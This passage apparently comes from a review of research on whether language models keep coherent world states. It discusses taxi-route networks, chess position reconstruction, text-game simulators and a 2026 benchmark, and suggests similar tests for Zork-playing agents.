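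The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and ran both tests. The networks differed only in size and in the routes they had learned from. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
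| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the city. The two new tests show that they often treated one place as two, and that two of the networks also failed to tell different places apart. These errors mattered when turns were changed at random. The network trained on shortest paths gave valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random.

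JerichoWorld's target covers the player's surroundings, much like the probe for the current intersection, so a system could get it right with an incoherent map of everything else. The taxi results also suggest a test for agents that may have learned Zork from walkthroughs. The researcher enters a few random valid actions for the agent, then checks whether it can get back to what it was doing.

In a text adventure, two histories can lead to the same full state but leave the player knowing different things, so the compression test should compare histories that support the same facts. For example, a player who has read the leaflet and put it back has reason to expect different things than a player who never opened the mailbox. The test also assumes fixed rules without chance, so the thief, who acts at random, would have to be removed.

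Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real chess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out each position. For a behavioural score, they played random sequences of four moves that were legal in the predicted position and counted how many were also legal in the real one. Counting wrong squares would be misleading, because a board missing one king can match the true position on more than 98% of squares and still make no sense.

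The share fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If every move is equally likely to be legal, a single move is legal about 88% of the time in the shortest games and 35% in the longest, since $0.88^4 \approx 0.60$ and $0.35^4 \approx 0.015$. GPT-4o is an old model, so the scoring method matters more than the numbers.

A similar score for Zork would compare the commands that are possible according to the agent's graph with those that work in the game. Mistaking an unlit lantern for a lit one would lower the score more than forgetting a statue. Computing the score would require a program that works out the possible commands from a graph, and no such program exists for Zork I as a whole.

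### Models that have to keep a world running

In next-state prediction, the model has to produce the new state in place of the game. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* stresses that these predictions are counterfactual, so they can cover commands the player never types. Jericho can check them by running each command from a saved game.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* The model received the complete true state, so it had nothing to remember, but it correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed.

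The researchers also separated changes that the player causes from those that happen on their own, such as a cup filling up under a running tap. GPT-4 got at most 77.1% of the first kind right and 49.7% of the second. Many errors involved arithmetic, such as calculating temperatures and elapsed time, so it would probably have made mistakes with a draining lantern too. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained newer models on the same data and again found that they all did much better when nothing changed.

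These results are for single steps. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with 59.9% accuracy per step would have the correct state after ten steps less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that every step changes something and that no error corrects another. Still, it shows why a low score in a long free run doesn't have to mean forgetting, since the model may have kept its record perfectly and applied the wrong rule.

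*World Agent*, from September 2026, tests models over longer stretches. Chen and colleagues gave eight models a story in instalments and had them enact its events by using software tools to change a world's state. They scored separately whether the events happened and whether they happened in the right relation to each other. Suppose a courier has to hand a card to a guard, who then opens a gate. A model can finish with both characters at an open gate without ever carrying out the handover, and a graph of the final positions and the gate would still be correct.

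Qwen 3.8 Max did best, with 0.813 for events and 0.738 for relations. The other seven models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 for events but only 0.51 to 0.63 for relations. The models were weakest on causes. On average, they satisfied 68% of the causal requirements when the world came with ready-made objects and rules, and 36% when they got only a map and had to build the rest. Half of the models were "Flash" versions, which companies design for speed and low cost. A language model did part of the grading.

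In another part of the test, the models predicted how a world would develop by itself. Their F1 on changed facts ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 when they were given the full rules, but only from 0.03 to 0.15 when they were given a general description of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered the world's dynamics.

The drop may show less than that. The models were much better at identifying which rules would take effect than at giving the resulting values, and exact values can't be worked out from a description that omits the numbers. A player who knows that the lantern will run out, but not when, would fail the same test. When the models could act and see the results after each step, their scores with the general description rose to between 0.16 and 0.53. This is closer to the position of an agent in a text adventure, which can correct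 its picture of the world after each of the game's replies.
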